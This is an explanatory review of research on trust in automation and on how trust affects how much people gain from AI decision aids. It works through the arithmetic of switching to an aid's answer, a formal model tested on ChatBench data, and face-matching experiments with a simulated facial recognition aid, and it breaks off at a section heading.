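# Trust in automation and the benefit people get from AI decision aids: the trust-by-phase interaction

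## Trust, reliance and the two phases of an aided task

A passport officer compares a traveller's face with a photograph and decides whether they show the same person. At many borders, a facial recognition system makes the same comparison. It turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar the two lists are, and displays "same" or "different" depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The officer sees this answer but still makes the decision. Human error rates above 30% are common in tests whose photographs vary as much as they do in practice, according to Carragher and Hancock (2022). They also cite a test in which passport-issuing staff were, on average, no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces. The staff's individual scores ranged from 57% to 95%.

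Psychologists call a system that advises people on decisions a decision aid. The hypothesis is that people who trust a decision aid gain more from its advice than people who do not.

Gain is a person's accuracy with the aid minus their accuracy without it, in percentage points. To measure it, an experimenter has each person do the task first alone (the baseline) and then with the aid's answers visible. These two parts of the experiment are the task phases.

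Trust is a feeling, following advice is a behavior, and accuracy is the result. These are more loosely linked than everyday speech suggests, so the hypothesis needs testing even though it can look obvious, since advice cannot help someone who ignores it.

### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most of this literature starts from that definition. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and researchers measure it by checking whether the person follows it.

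The most widely cited definition at the time described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention, and some authors identified trust with the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See distinguish these using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an officer may believe that the system seldom errs, feel comfortable depending on it (trust), intend to go along with it in doubtful cases, and press the button marked "same" (reliance).

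Trust in automation does not always lead to reliance on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour independently of trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. An officer ordered to accept the system's answer would be an example.

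Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance and concluded that the two are related, but too weakly for either to stand in for the other. Patton adds that researchers often acknowledge this and then use one as a proxy anyway. The definitions also don't settle which one influences the other. Patton cites an early suggestion by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that depending on a machine raises trust in it, because people want to trust what they already depend on.

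The word "reliance" can mislead because researchers use it in two senses. Patton uses "dependence" for the general behaviour, "reliance" for agreeing with an alarm system when it stays silent, and "compliance" for agreeing when it sounds. Research on AI advice mostly uses "reliance" for the general behaviour, so an officer who follows the system's advice is relying on it whether the advice is "same" or "different".

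### Too much reliance and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its names for the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show up as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they trace much of it to alarms that go off falsely. (They had a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for what this does to the people left working alongside it.)

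Newer work on AI advice applies the idea to single answers. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. The older usage had more to do with policy. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), defines its terms by what a rational decision maker would do. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the best results, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would.

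The same behavior can count as overreliance under one usage and not the other. Suppose an officer is right 80 times in 100 alone, the system is right 95 times in 100, and the officer cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. The best available policy is then to follow the system every time, which is not misuse under the army report's definition. Under the newer definition, the officer has overrelied the five times the system was wrong. A person can therefore overrely in the newer sense and still gain a lot from the system. The rest of this discussion uses the newer sense.

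Dzindolet and colleagues also describe an experiment that measured both errors. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and about half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. After each slide, a "contrast detector" displayed "present" or "absent" and the participant answered. Depending on the group, the detector was right on 60%, 75% or 90% of slides. The probability that a participant erred was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right, and the pattern held at every level of reliability. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse than disuse. These figures don't show how many of those errors people would have made without the detector, but a baseline phase provides that comparison.

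Behind misuse and disuse, on Lee and See's account, lies a mismatch between trust and the machine. Calibration is their word for how well a person's trust corresponds to what the automation can really do. When trust exceeds capability they speak of overtrust, which may lead to misuse; when it falls short they speak of distrust, which may lead to disuse. They add two finer properties:

- Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large difference in what systems can do produces only a small difference in how far a person trusts them.
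- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment, instead of to the system as a whole.

Specificity matters at the passport desk because a system might do very well on recent, evenly lit photographs and badly on ten-year-old ones. An officer whose overall trust matches the system's average accuracy would be well calibrated by most measures, but could still follow its advice on the photographs where it does badly.

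Lee and See also discuss what people should base their trust on, drawing on Lee's earlier work with the psychologist Neville Moray. People can use the automation's performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). A new user has little evidence of a system's performance but may have a clear statement of its purpose, so they can trust it highly before seeing it do anything.

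### From plant operators to relative trust

Bonnie Muir did much to establish the study of trust in machines as a measurable quantity. In the late 1980s, she applied theories of trust between people to operators of automated plant. According to Dzindolet and colleagues' summary of the theory, operators should find automation trustworthy if it is predictable and dependable and inspires faith that it will behave well in new situations. Muir expected trust to drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly.

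Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the theory in two experiments on a simulated process plant. Operators' trust ratings mainly tracked how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's overall performance. Trust and use were strongly and positively correlated, with operators using automation they trusted and taking manual control where they distrusted it. They also watched trusted automation less.

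This classic result has been disputed. The atlas kept by FORRT, a group that catalogues replications in the behavioural sciences, lists one attempt to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II*, from 2021, and marks it as failed. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) reports a replication with 12 students and a rebuilt milk-pasteurising simulation, followed by further experiments. Lee stresses that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, which contradicts Muir and Moray's finding that faith was important early on. This contradiction concerns how trust develops rather than the correlation between trust and use, but it is still a reason not to rely too heavily on one small set of plant experiments.

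John Lee and Moray added operators' confidence in their own skill, the factor most important to the present hypothesis. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or automatically, and could switch at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in manual control. According to the account that came out of this work, operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise tend to keep manual control.

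Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation behind these studies, fitted a time-series model to the data. Trust, self-confidence and a bias term for each individual together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. Dzindolet and colleagues note that participants in these studies rarely changed their allocation within a session, even after a failure, and that some people preferred manual control and others automation. If so, the individual biases may account for much of that variance. Lee found that these biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

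Relative trust is a person's trust in the system minus their self-confidence. An officer who rates their trust at 7 out of 10 and their confidence in their own judgment at 9 has a relative trust of −2. According to Lee and Moray's account, this officer will often overrule the system despite thinking well of it, while an officer with the same trust but a self-confidence of 4 has a relative trust of +3 and will mostly follow it.

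Later evidence fits this. In Patton's three experiments, which used a warehouse-management task and a search for hostile ships, the difference between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people chose to use the automation. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a version of the soldier-spotting task in which students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's, then chose whose answers would determine their pay. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants explained the choice by writing that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves.

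By the 2010s, researchers had identified so many factors affecting trust that they were hard to keep track of. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers and grouped these factors into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's existing tendency to trust, which comes from personality and background. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload and task difficulty. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including experience of how it behaves.

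These layers of trust affect what a questionnaire measures. Before first use, answers must reflect disposition, the setting and whatever the person has heard about the aid; afterwards they also reflect how the session went. People disposed to trust automation do not necessarily rely on it carelessly. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They call the result unexpected and suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

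### Trust as a moderator

Most of the plant studies tested whether trust predicts the *use* of automation. The hypothesis about gain is that trust changes how much an aid improves a person's *accuracy*, which makes trust a moderator rather than a predictor.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes trust as a mediator between a system's properties and the user's decision to hand over control. A mediator is a link in a causal chain. A more reliable system produces more trust, which produces more use, and if trust stayed fixed, reliability would not affect use through trust. A moderator is a variable on which the size or direction of another effect depends, and it need not lie on the path between cause and outcome. Calling trust a moderator here means that receiving advice affects accuracy differently for people who trust the aid more and people who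 trust it less. Trust can be a mediator for one question and a moderator for another.

Suppose, for example, that everyone gets 80% of face pairs right without the aid, and that with it trusting users get 92% right and the others get 86%.

| Group | Baseline | Aided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Other users | 80% | 86% | 6 points |

Both groups improve. The trust-by-phase interaction is the difference between their gains, 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points. The same table in the form of an equation is

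accuracy = 80 + 6 × phase + 0 × trust + 6 × (phase × trust),

where phase is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the aided part, and trust is 1 for a trusting user and 0 for anyone else. The first 6 is the gain of the less trusting users. The 0 records that the groups did equally well at baseline. The last 6 applies only to a trusting user in the aided phase, and it is the interaction.

An interaction is easy to confuse with a difference between groups. If trusting users had gone from 85% accuracy without the aid to 91% with it, and the others from 80% to 86%, both groups would have gained 6 points and the interaction would be zero. The trusting users would have been 5 points more accurate in both phases. Researchers who measured only the aided phase could not distinguish this case from one in which the benefit depended on trust.

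The interaction can also be negative. If trusting users rose from 80% to 84% while the others rose from 80% to 86%, the interaction would be −2 points, meaning that the more trusting people gained less from the same aid.

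## How trust turns into a gain or a loss

Advice changes a person's accuracy only when it changes their answer. If an officer thinks two photographs show the same person and the system displays "same", the officer will press "same" whether or not they trust the system. Trust matters when the officer's answer differs from the system's. The gain therefore depends on how often the answers differ, which one is correct when they do, and how often the officer switches to the system's answer.

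### The arithmetic of disagreement

In a task with two possible answers, exactly one side of every disagreement is right. Let D1 be the share of all cases in which the aid is right and the person, working alone, would be wrong. Let D2 be the share in which the person would be right and the aid is wrong. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the aid's answer. It may differ between the two situations, so let r1 be the switch rate when the aid is right and r2 the switch rate when it is wrong. Assume also that people never change an answer the aid agrees with. Every switch to a right answer then removes an error and every switch to a wrong one adds an error, which gives

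gain = r1 × D1 − r2 × D2.

This formula and the example below are arithmetic worked out here, not results from an experiment.

The aid's standalone accuracy is the share of cases that both get right, plus D1. The person's own accuracy is the same share plus D2. Subtracting one from the other shows that D1 − D2 equals the aid's accuracy minus the person's. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad switches at a single rate r in both situations, and for them the formula shrinks to

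gain = r × (aid accuracy − own accuracy).

If trust raises r, more trust means a larger gain from an aid that is more accurate than the person and a larger loss from one that is less accurate. When the aid and the person are equally accurate, trust does not affect the gain.

Suppose a person working alone is right on 82% of face pairs and an aid is right on 95%, like the aid in the face-matching experiment that tested the hypothesis directly. If their errors are independent, the pairs the person gets wrong are no harder for the aid than any others, so D1 = 0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171 and D2 = 0.82 × 0.05 = 0.041. In 1,000 pairs, the aid has 171 chances to correct the person and 41 to mislead them. They agree on the other 788 and are both wrong on 9 of those.

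| Response to disagreement | r1 | r2 | Gain | Aided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 30% of the time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.9 points | 85.9% |
| Switches 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9.1 points | 91.1% |
| Full deference | 1 | 1 | 13.0 points | 95.0% |
| Perfect discrimination | 1 | 0 | 17.1 points | 99.1% |

If one person switches 70% of the time and another 30% because they differ in trust, the trust-by-phase interaction is 9.1 − 3.9 = 5.2 points. The more trusting person overrelies more, following wrong advice on about 29 pairs in 1,000 instead of 12, but still gains more overall because they accept about 120 corrections instead of 51.

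With an aid that is only 75% accurate, the person who switches 30% of the time loses 2.1 points and the one who switches 70% of the time loses 4.9. With an aid no better than chance, which experimenters have also tried, they would lose 9.6 and 22.4 points.

The same aid can be more accurate than one user and less accurate than another. Carragher and Hancock cite a test of passport-issuing staff in which individual accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. With an aid that is 95% accurate and a switch rate of 0.7, the weakest of these staff would gain almost 27 percentage points. The strongest would gain nothing, however much they trusted the aid.

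### Telling good advice from bad

A person who always defers to the aid can only match its accuracy. To do better, they must switch to its answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a cautious but discerning person accepts half of the aid's corrections and a tenth of its misleading answers. Their gain is 0.5 × 0.171 − 0.1 × 0.041, or 8.1 points, and wrong advice misleads them on 4 pairs in 1,000. That gain is only one point less than that of someone who trusts the aid more and switches 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

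Poor discrimination can also cancel the benefit of a good aid. If the aid's mistakes look convincing and its correct answers do not, a person might accept 90% of the mistakes and 20% of the correct answers. Their accuracy would then fall by about 0.3 points, even though the aid is 13 points more accurate than they are.

The value of discrimination depends on whether the person and the aid make the same mistakes. If the person also fails on every pair the aid gets wrong, D2 is zero and D1 is 0.13. Following the aid then never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but even perfect discrimination brings the person only to 95%. If their mistakes never coincide, perfect discrimination brings the person to 100%. This overlap makes no difference for a person with a single switch rate, because D1 − D2 is 0.13 in every case.

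The formula also assumes that people's own judgement is as good with the aid as without it. Their own judgement may be worse with the aid, because a person who expects to follow it may look at the photographs less carefully. Muir and Moray's operators similarly watched automation less when they trusted it.

Considering an aid's advice can also take time away from solving the problem. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a case in which the aid is right 70% of the time and the person, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The person thinks about the advice and accepts it in half the cases. In the other half, they have less time left to solve the problem themselves, and their accuracy falls to 40%. Their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 55%, which is lower than the 60% they would have achieved by ignoring the aid, even though the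 aid is more accurate than they are.

In this example, accuracy rises in a straight line as the person accepts more of the advice. They break even at an acceptance rate of two thirds and do best by accepting everything. The paper calls this paradoxical because treating the aid as an aid, by weighing its advice and sometimes rejecting it, appears to be counterproductive. The time lost to using the aid also makes trust matter more. Each extra 10 percentage points of acceptance adds 3 points of accuracy, but would add only 1 if rejecting advice left the person's accuracy at 60%.

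### When the person and the AI share evidence

People are usually more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they are unsure or when the advice looks strong. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of a person who weighs evidence in this way.

The model represents evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose an officer's evidence is four times as probable if the photographs show the same person, and the system's evidence is nine times as probable if they show different people. The officer's log-likelihood ratio is log 4, or about +1.39, and the system's is −log 9, or about −2.20. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the officer should add these numbers. The total is −0.81, which is negative,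 so the better answer is "different".

Trust acts as a weight that multiplies the AI's number. At a weight of 1, the officer counts the AI's evidence in full. At a weight of 0.5, −2.20 becomes −1.10, the total becomes +0.29, and the officer sticks with "same". In terms of odds, this officer treats nine-to-one evidence as three-to-one.

Kong and colleagues infer this weight from people's choices, not from a questionnaire, so it is closer to what other researchers call reliance. They explain that it captures an extra discount people apply to the AI's evidence, not a belief about how good the AI is. An accurate statement of the strength of that evidence already takes the AI's ability into account, so a person who accepted the statement would have no reason to discount it again for a mediocre AI.

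The model treats evidence as a collection of cues. Its other main quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared cues twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Suppose an officer notices a hairline that suggests "same" (+1.0) and a scar that suggests "different" (−1.5). The total is −0.5, so the officer leans towards "different". The system uses only the hairline, so it displays "same" with a strength of +1.0. This adds no new evidence, so the officer's answer should stay "different". An officer who counts the advice as new evidence at full weight gets −0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5 and switches to "same". An officer with a trust weight of 0.3 makes the same mistake but gets −0.2 and stays with "different".

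Kong and colleagues prove that when people completely neglect the overlap, the AI can lower accuracy only if the overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust weight. This threshold is 75% for a trust weight of 0.5 and 50% for a weight of 1. Above it, a weak AI makes the person less accurate than they were alone (impairment, in their terms). A somewhat better AI makes the pair more accurate than either alone (complementarity), and a very good AI would be more accurate without the person (automation).

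Below that level of overlap, even an AI that is less accurate than the person improves their decisions. The earlier rule that a worse aid does harm was for a person with a single switch rate. Someone who weighs the strength of evidence switches mainly when their own evidence is weak, which is when they are most likely to be wrong, so r1 is higher than r2. The model assumes that the person learns how strong the AI's evidence is, which they cannot do from a screen that displays only "same" or "different".

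Trust moves the boundaries between these regions. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone and already has 90% of the AI's cues. When the model's thresholds are converted into accuracies, the AI must be right about 71% of the time to help this person at a trust weight of 0.5, and about 74% at a weight of 1. Low trust therefore protects the person from a weak AI that adds few new cues. If the person has only 50% of the AI's cues, the AI alone is more accurate than the two together once it is right about 80% of the time at a trust weight of 0.5, and about 82% at a weight of 1. Higher trust therefore lets the person make better use of a strong AI.

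So the best trust weight is not always 1. For someone who ignores overlap entirely, the equations give the best weight as

h × (1 − λ) / (h − λ × a),

where λ is the overlap and h and a are the capabilities of the person and the AI, on a scale that rises with accuracy. The result is 1 if there is no overlap or if the two are equally capable. It is below 1 for a weaker AI and above 1 for a stronger one. For the person at 76% with 90% overlap and an AI at 74%, it comes to 0.36. With 50% overlap and an AI at 81%, it is 2, because the AI then has three quarters of the person's cues as well as many of its own, and the person is giving their own view too much weight.

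A yes-or-no answer depends only on the relative size of the two weights. A person who neglects overlap but happens to have this trust weight therefore makes the same decisions as an ideal reasoner, because the two errors cancel out.

The harm from double-counting can be small. The person at 76% with 90% overlap loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy at a trust weight of 1, according to the model's accuracy formula, whatever the AI's capability.

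### What ChatBench users did with advice

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset that Serina Chang and colleagues published in 2025. In it, 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, each with a randomly assigned AI assistant, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used the part of the data in which workers first answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer. Their estimates come from 2,199 pairs of first and final answers by 315 workers, limited to cases where the AI recommended a definite option.

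Accuracy rose 21 points, from 61.2% to 82.4%. The gain was about 8 points larger with GPT-4o than with Llama, although workers treated the two assistants almost identically. The chance of a correct final answer, given whether the worker's initial answer and the AI's answer were right, did not detectably differ between the assistants. Kong and colleagues attribute about 93% of the difference in gain to the AIs' capabilities. In the gain formula, the switch rates were about the same for both assistants, while D1 and D2 differed.

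With GPT-4o, the pair reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that the AI's recommendations achieved alone. With Llama, the pair reached 79.5% and the AI alone reached 78.7%, results too close to tell apart.

The estimated trust weight was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers gave the AI's evidence between a quarter and a third of the weight it deserved. A different estimation method gave 0.254. Workers could discount the AI's evidence this much and still follow GPT-4o on 70% of disagreements because the evidence was often very strong. Workers who called themselves very confident were right 78.7% of the time, or odds of about 3.7 to 1. Where an AI had answered a question correctly in every trial run, the researchers capped its odds at 199 to 1. A trust weight of 0.285 shrinks those odds to about 4.5 to 1, still slightly higher than a very confident worker's.

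These workers could probably also tell good advice from bad to some extent. The reported figures imply that GPT-4o's users were correct about 60% of the time on their own. If they had switched to its answer on 70% of disagreements regardless of who was right, the gain formula predicts that they would have gained about 20 points, but they gained about 25.

To estimate the gain from better-calibrated trust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for settling disagreements between the worker and the AI. It picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. For GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI on about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. For Llama, the benefit was almost nothing according to the paper's abstract, but in the detailed results the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong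 and colleagues suggest the rule did worse because workers could read and judge Llama's reasoning, while the rule could not.

The ChatBench results are much less informative about double-counting. One method put the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the other put it at 48% and 37%, so the methods disagree about which has more overlap. The data also do not determine how far workers allowed for overlap. But with a trust weight of 0.285, the model predicts harm only if overlap exceeds about 86%, and all four estimates are far below that.

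Both AI models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the figures help explain how people use advice but not how much today's AI could help them. The figures also do not test the hypothesis about trust, because Kong and colleagues estimated a single weight for all the workers and did not compare the gains of people who trusted the AI more with the gains of those who trusted it less.

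### Advice as an opinion and advice as a trigger

Psychologists have used evidence-accumulation models to study what happens between seeing the advice and pressing the button. In these models, which Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, a person samples evidence from the task until the total for one possible answer reaches a threshold, and then gives that answer. In the version used for decision aids, each answer has its own running total, and the totals race to the threshold. How quickly a total grows reflects how efficiently the person is processing information, and the height of the threshold reflects how cautious they are. Researchers fit the model to response times as well as choices, which lets them separate processes that accuracy scores alone would mix together.

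Advice can affect the race in two ways. It can make the total for the recommended answer grow faster (excitation) or make the total for the other answer grow more slowly (inhibition). Strong enough excitation can carry the recommended answer over the threshold without any of the person's own evidence. Inhibition only makes the other answer harder to reach, so the person still needs evidence of their own before they respond.

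In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues reported an experiment that used a simulated air traffic control task. Participants had eight seconds to decide whether each pair of aircraft would pass too close to each other. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions, half alone and half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy was 94% when the advice was correct, compared with 89% on matching trials without the aid. It dropped to 73% when the advice was incorrect.

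The aid was barely more accurate than the participants, so by the gain formula, always following it would have added only about a point. Their overall accuracy with the aid works out at about 92%, roughly 3 points higher than their accuracy alone and 2 points higher than the aid's. They could only have beaten the aid by telling some of its correct advice from its wrong advice. Correct advice appears to have fixed about 45% of the errors they would otherwise have made, while wrong advice overturned about 18% of their right answers, assuming they would have scored 89% on those trials too.

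One explanation, based on the fitted model, is that participants used the advice almost entirely through inhibition and kept looking at the aircraft. They had a reason to keep looking, because the researchers had warned them that accepting wrong advice would cost much more than rejecting right advice, and the payment scheme made it nine times as costly. People without that incentive might defer to the advice more.

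In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) then used the same kind of task to compare an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. Each aid improved accuracy when its advice was right and caused extra errors when it was wrong. When participants overruled wrong advice and answered correctly, they took longer than on matching trials without an aid. The 75% aid had smaller effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it less.

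The model fits also differed between the two aids. With the 75% aid, participants mostly judged the aircraft for themselves while taking the aid's advice into account. With the 95% aid, the advice itself counted as evidence for the recommended answer, so it influenced the decision more directly. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes this as the general pattern. People rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable.

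That policy is sensible under the gain formula. For someone who is right 89% of the time, always deferring to an aid that is 95% accurate would raise accuracy by 6 percentage points, while always deferring to one that is 75% accurate would lower it by 14. The guide also reanalyses an experiment in which participants had to watch for particular aircraft call signs during some blocks of trials, in addition to their main task. Excitation was weaker in those blocks, while inhibition remained. So how a person uses advice depends on what else they have to do, as well as on the aid.

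People who let the 95% or 75% aid influence their decisions more directly also tended to report more trust in it. *Automated decision aids* interprets this correlation as a possible sign of how trust affects decisions. If so, trust should raise both r1 and r2, leading to more corrections and more errors of overreliance, and the balance between them should depend on how the aid compares with the person. But depending on the aid could also increase trust in it, as Sheridan's suggestion about dependence and trust implies.

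## A direct test: trust and facial recognition advice

If trust raises both switch rates, an aid far more accurate than its users should most help the users who trust it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested this prediction with the passport officer's task.

Psychologists call this task one-to-one face matching. A pair is a match if both photographs show the same person and a mismatch if they do not. Matching is easy with familiar faces, but with strangers the average person gets 10% to 30% of pairs wrong on standard tests. The task is a good way to test the hypothesis because every pair has a known right answer and the best algorithms now do as well as or better than the best human observers, so when an ordinary person disagrees with a good system, the person is usually wrong.

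### Five earlier experiments

The study grew out of five experiments that Carragher and Hancock had pre-registered, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In each experiment, online participants in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with an aid's answers on the screen. A control group did the second half without help, which showed how much accuracy would have changed anyway through practice or fatigue.

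The aid was a simulated facial recognition system. Its answers came from a real neural network that had classified all 168 face pairs correctly. Carragher and Hancock wanted to know whether people would catch mistakes, so they reversed some of the answers. In most versions, they chose the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold between "same" and "different", the pairs the network had come closest to getting wrong. Earlier researchers had used invented systems that were right only 50% or 60% of the time, and had not measured how well participants did alone.

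The table gives average accuracy for each version of the aid. Participants knew exactly how accurate their aid was, except in the two groups marked "undisclosed".

| Version of the aid | Aid alone | People alone | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Slightly less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
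| Slightly less accurate, undisclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errors on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Near chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Near chance, undisclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The good aids raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points, while accuracy in the control groups changed by about one point at most. But every group with a good aid scored well below the aid alone, closing between 36% and 50% of the gap between their own accuracy and the aid's. Adding a similarity score, which could have helped people see when the system was unsure, made no significant difference, and neither did hiding the aid's accuracy.

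Carragher and Hancock expected one group to outperform its aid, because that aid made mistakes only on pairs that at least 89% of unaided people had judged correctly. Users should have been able to overrule these obvious errors and accept the rest of the advice. They still scored about 8 points below the aid, and wrong advice lowered accuracy even on these easy pairs.

The results for the near-chance aid were more encouraging. Someone who adopted its answer in 36% to 50% of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, would have lost 7 to 11 points, but the actual losses were a point or less and not statistically significant. Even participants who had been told only that the aid would be right on "most" trials lost this little, so they had apparently noticed that it was poor. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people may judge a system by whether it fails on pairs they find easy.

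### Preferences after the task

At the end of these experiments, participants had answered questions about computers and people as face matchers. Carragher and colleagues went back to these unused answers in the first of their two 2024 experiments. The 101 people who had worked with the 97.6% aid had raised their average accuracy from 75.8% to 85.0%, and the researchers looked at which of them had gained most.

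Participants said whose help they would choose if they did the task again. The 50 who chose the computer had gained 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.6 points for the 51 who chose another person. The difference was smaller on a question about ability. People who thought a computer was probably better than they were had gained 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for people who thought they were better.

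These results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. None of the questions mentioned trust, so Carragher and colleagues had to infer it from favourable answers. Participants also answered the questions after the task, so the gain could have produced the favourable attitude. Someone who sensed that the computer had helped them might choose it again for that reason. The second experiment dealt with both problems.

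### The pre-registered experiment

Carragher and colleagues recruited 174 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed data from 160. Most of the other 14 had not finished the task or had failed an attention check. One check asked participants how accurate the aid was supposed to be, so everyone in the analysis knew this figure.

The faces came from the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2, which has 80 pairs. The researchers divided them into two sets of 40, each with 20 matches and 20 mismatches. Half the participants judged Set A alone and Set B with the aid, and the other half did the reverse, which psychologists call counterbalancing. If one set were easier, it would raise baseline accuracy for half the participants and aided accuracy for the other half, so it could not create an average gain by itself.

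After judging 40 pairs alone, participants saw three examples of the aid's answers, two right and one wrong. The researchers reminded them that the aid would be right on 95% of trials, then asked whether they trusted the system to help them with the task, yes or no. Participants also rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own face matching, each from 0 to 10. The two ratings give each person's relative trust. Participants then judged the other 40 pairs with the aid's answer displayed beneath the question. Because of this order, the trust answers could reflect the instructions and the three examples but not the experience of using the aid.

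The aid was again simulated. The real network got 78 of the 80 pairs right, with one error on a match and one on a mismatch. The researchers wanted one error of each kind in each set, so they reversed its answers on two more pairs, again choosing those closest to the threshold. Every participant therefore saw the aid make two mistakes in 40 pairs, an accuracy of 95%. Participants received no feedback during the task, so they did not learn which answers were wrong.

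Average accuracy rose from 82.2% without the aid to 91.3% with it, closing about 71% of the gap to the aid's own accuracy of 95%. This experiment had no unaided control group, but practice is unlikely to explain a 9-point rise because accuracy barely changed in the earlier control groups.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in people's scores into parts associated with the task phase, trust, and their interaction. For each part, it gives an F value, which compares that part with the unexplained variation, and a p value, which is the probability of an F at least that large if there were no real effect. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect accounts for after excluding the variation explained by the other effects.

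| Effect | What it tests | F(1, 158) | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task phase | Whether people were more accurate with the aid | 68.07 | below .001 | 0.30 |
| Trust | Whether trusting people were more accurate over both phases together | 0.02 | .894 | 0.00 |
| Trust by phase | Whether trusting people gained more | 5.53 | .020 | 0.03 |

The interaction in the last row is the result the hypothesis predicts. The median gain was 10.0 points for people who said they trusted the system and 6.25 for those who said they did not. One pair is worth 2.5 points, so the difference is one and a half pairs out of 40. The effect is small compared with that of the aid itself, which helped both groups.

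The hypothesis is about gains, so the absence of an overall effect of trust does not count against it. The two groups had almost equal accuracy over both phases together, so the group that gained more must have started lower and finished higher. Estimated from the reported statistics, the mean gains were roughly 10 points for the trusting group and 5.5 for the other, with the trusting group starting about 2 points behind and finishing about 2 points ahead. The baseline difference was not statistically significant, but it accounts for around half of the difference in gain, and people who start lower have more room to improve.

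The groups were also very unequal. The researchers had expected a roughly even split, but 130 people said they trusted the system and 30 said they did not. In the earlier data, about half the participants had preferred a computer's help to a person's, but 79% did this time. Carragher and colleagues suggest that the examples may have impressed people because they included difficult pairs that the system got right. Attitudes to such systems may also have changed between the two rounds of data collection, in 2021 and early 2023.

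### Trust and self-confidence

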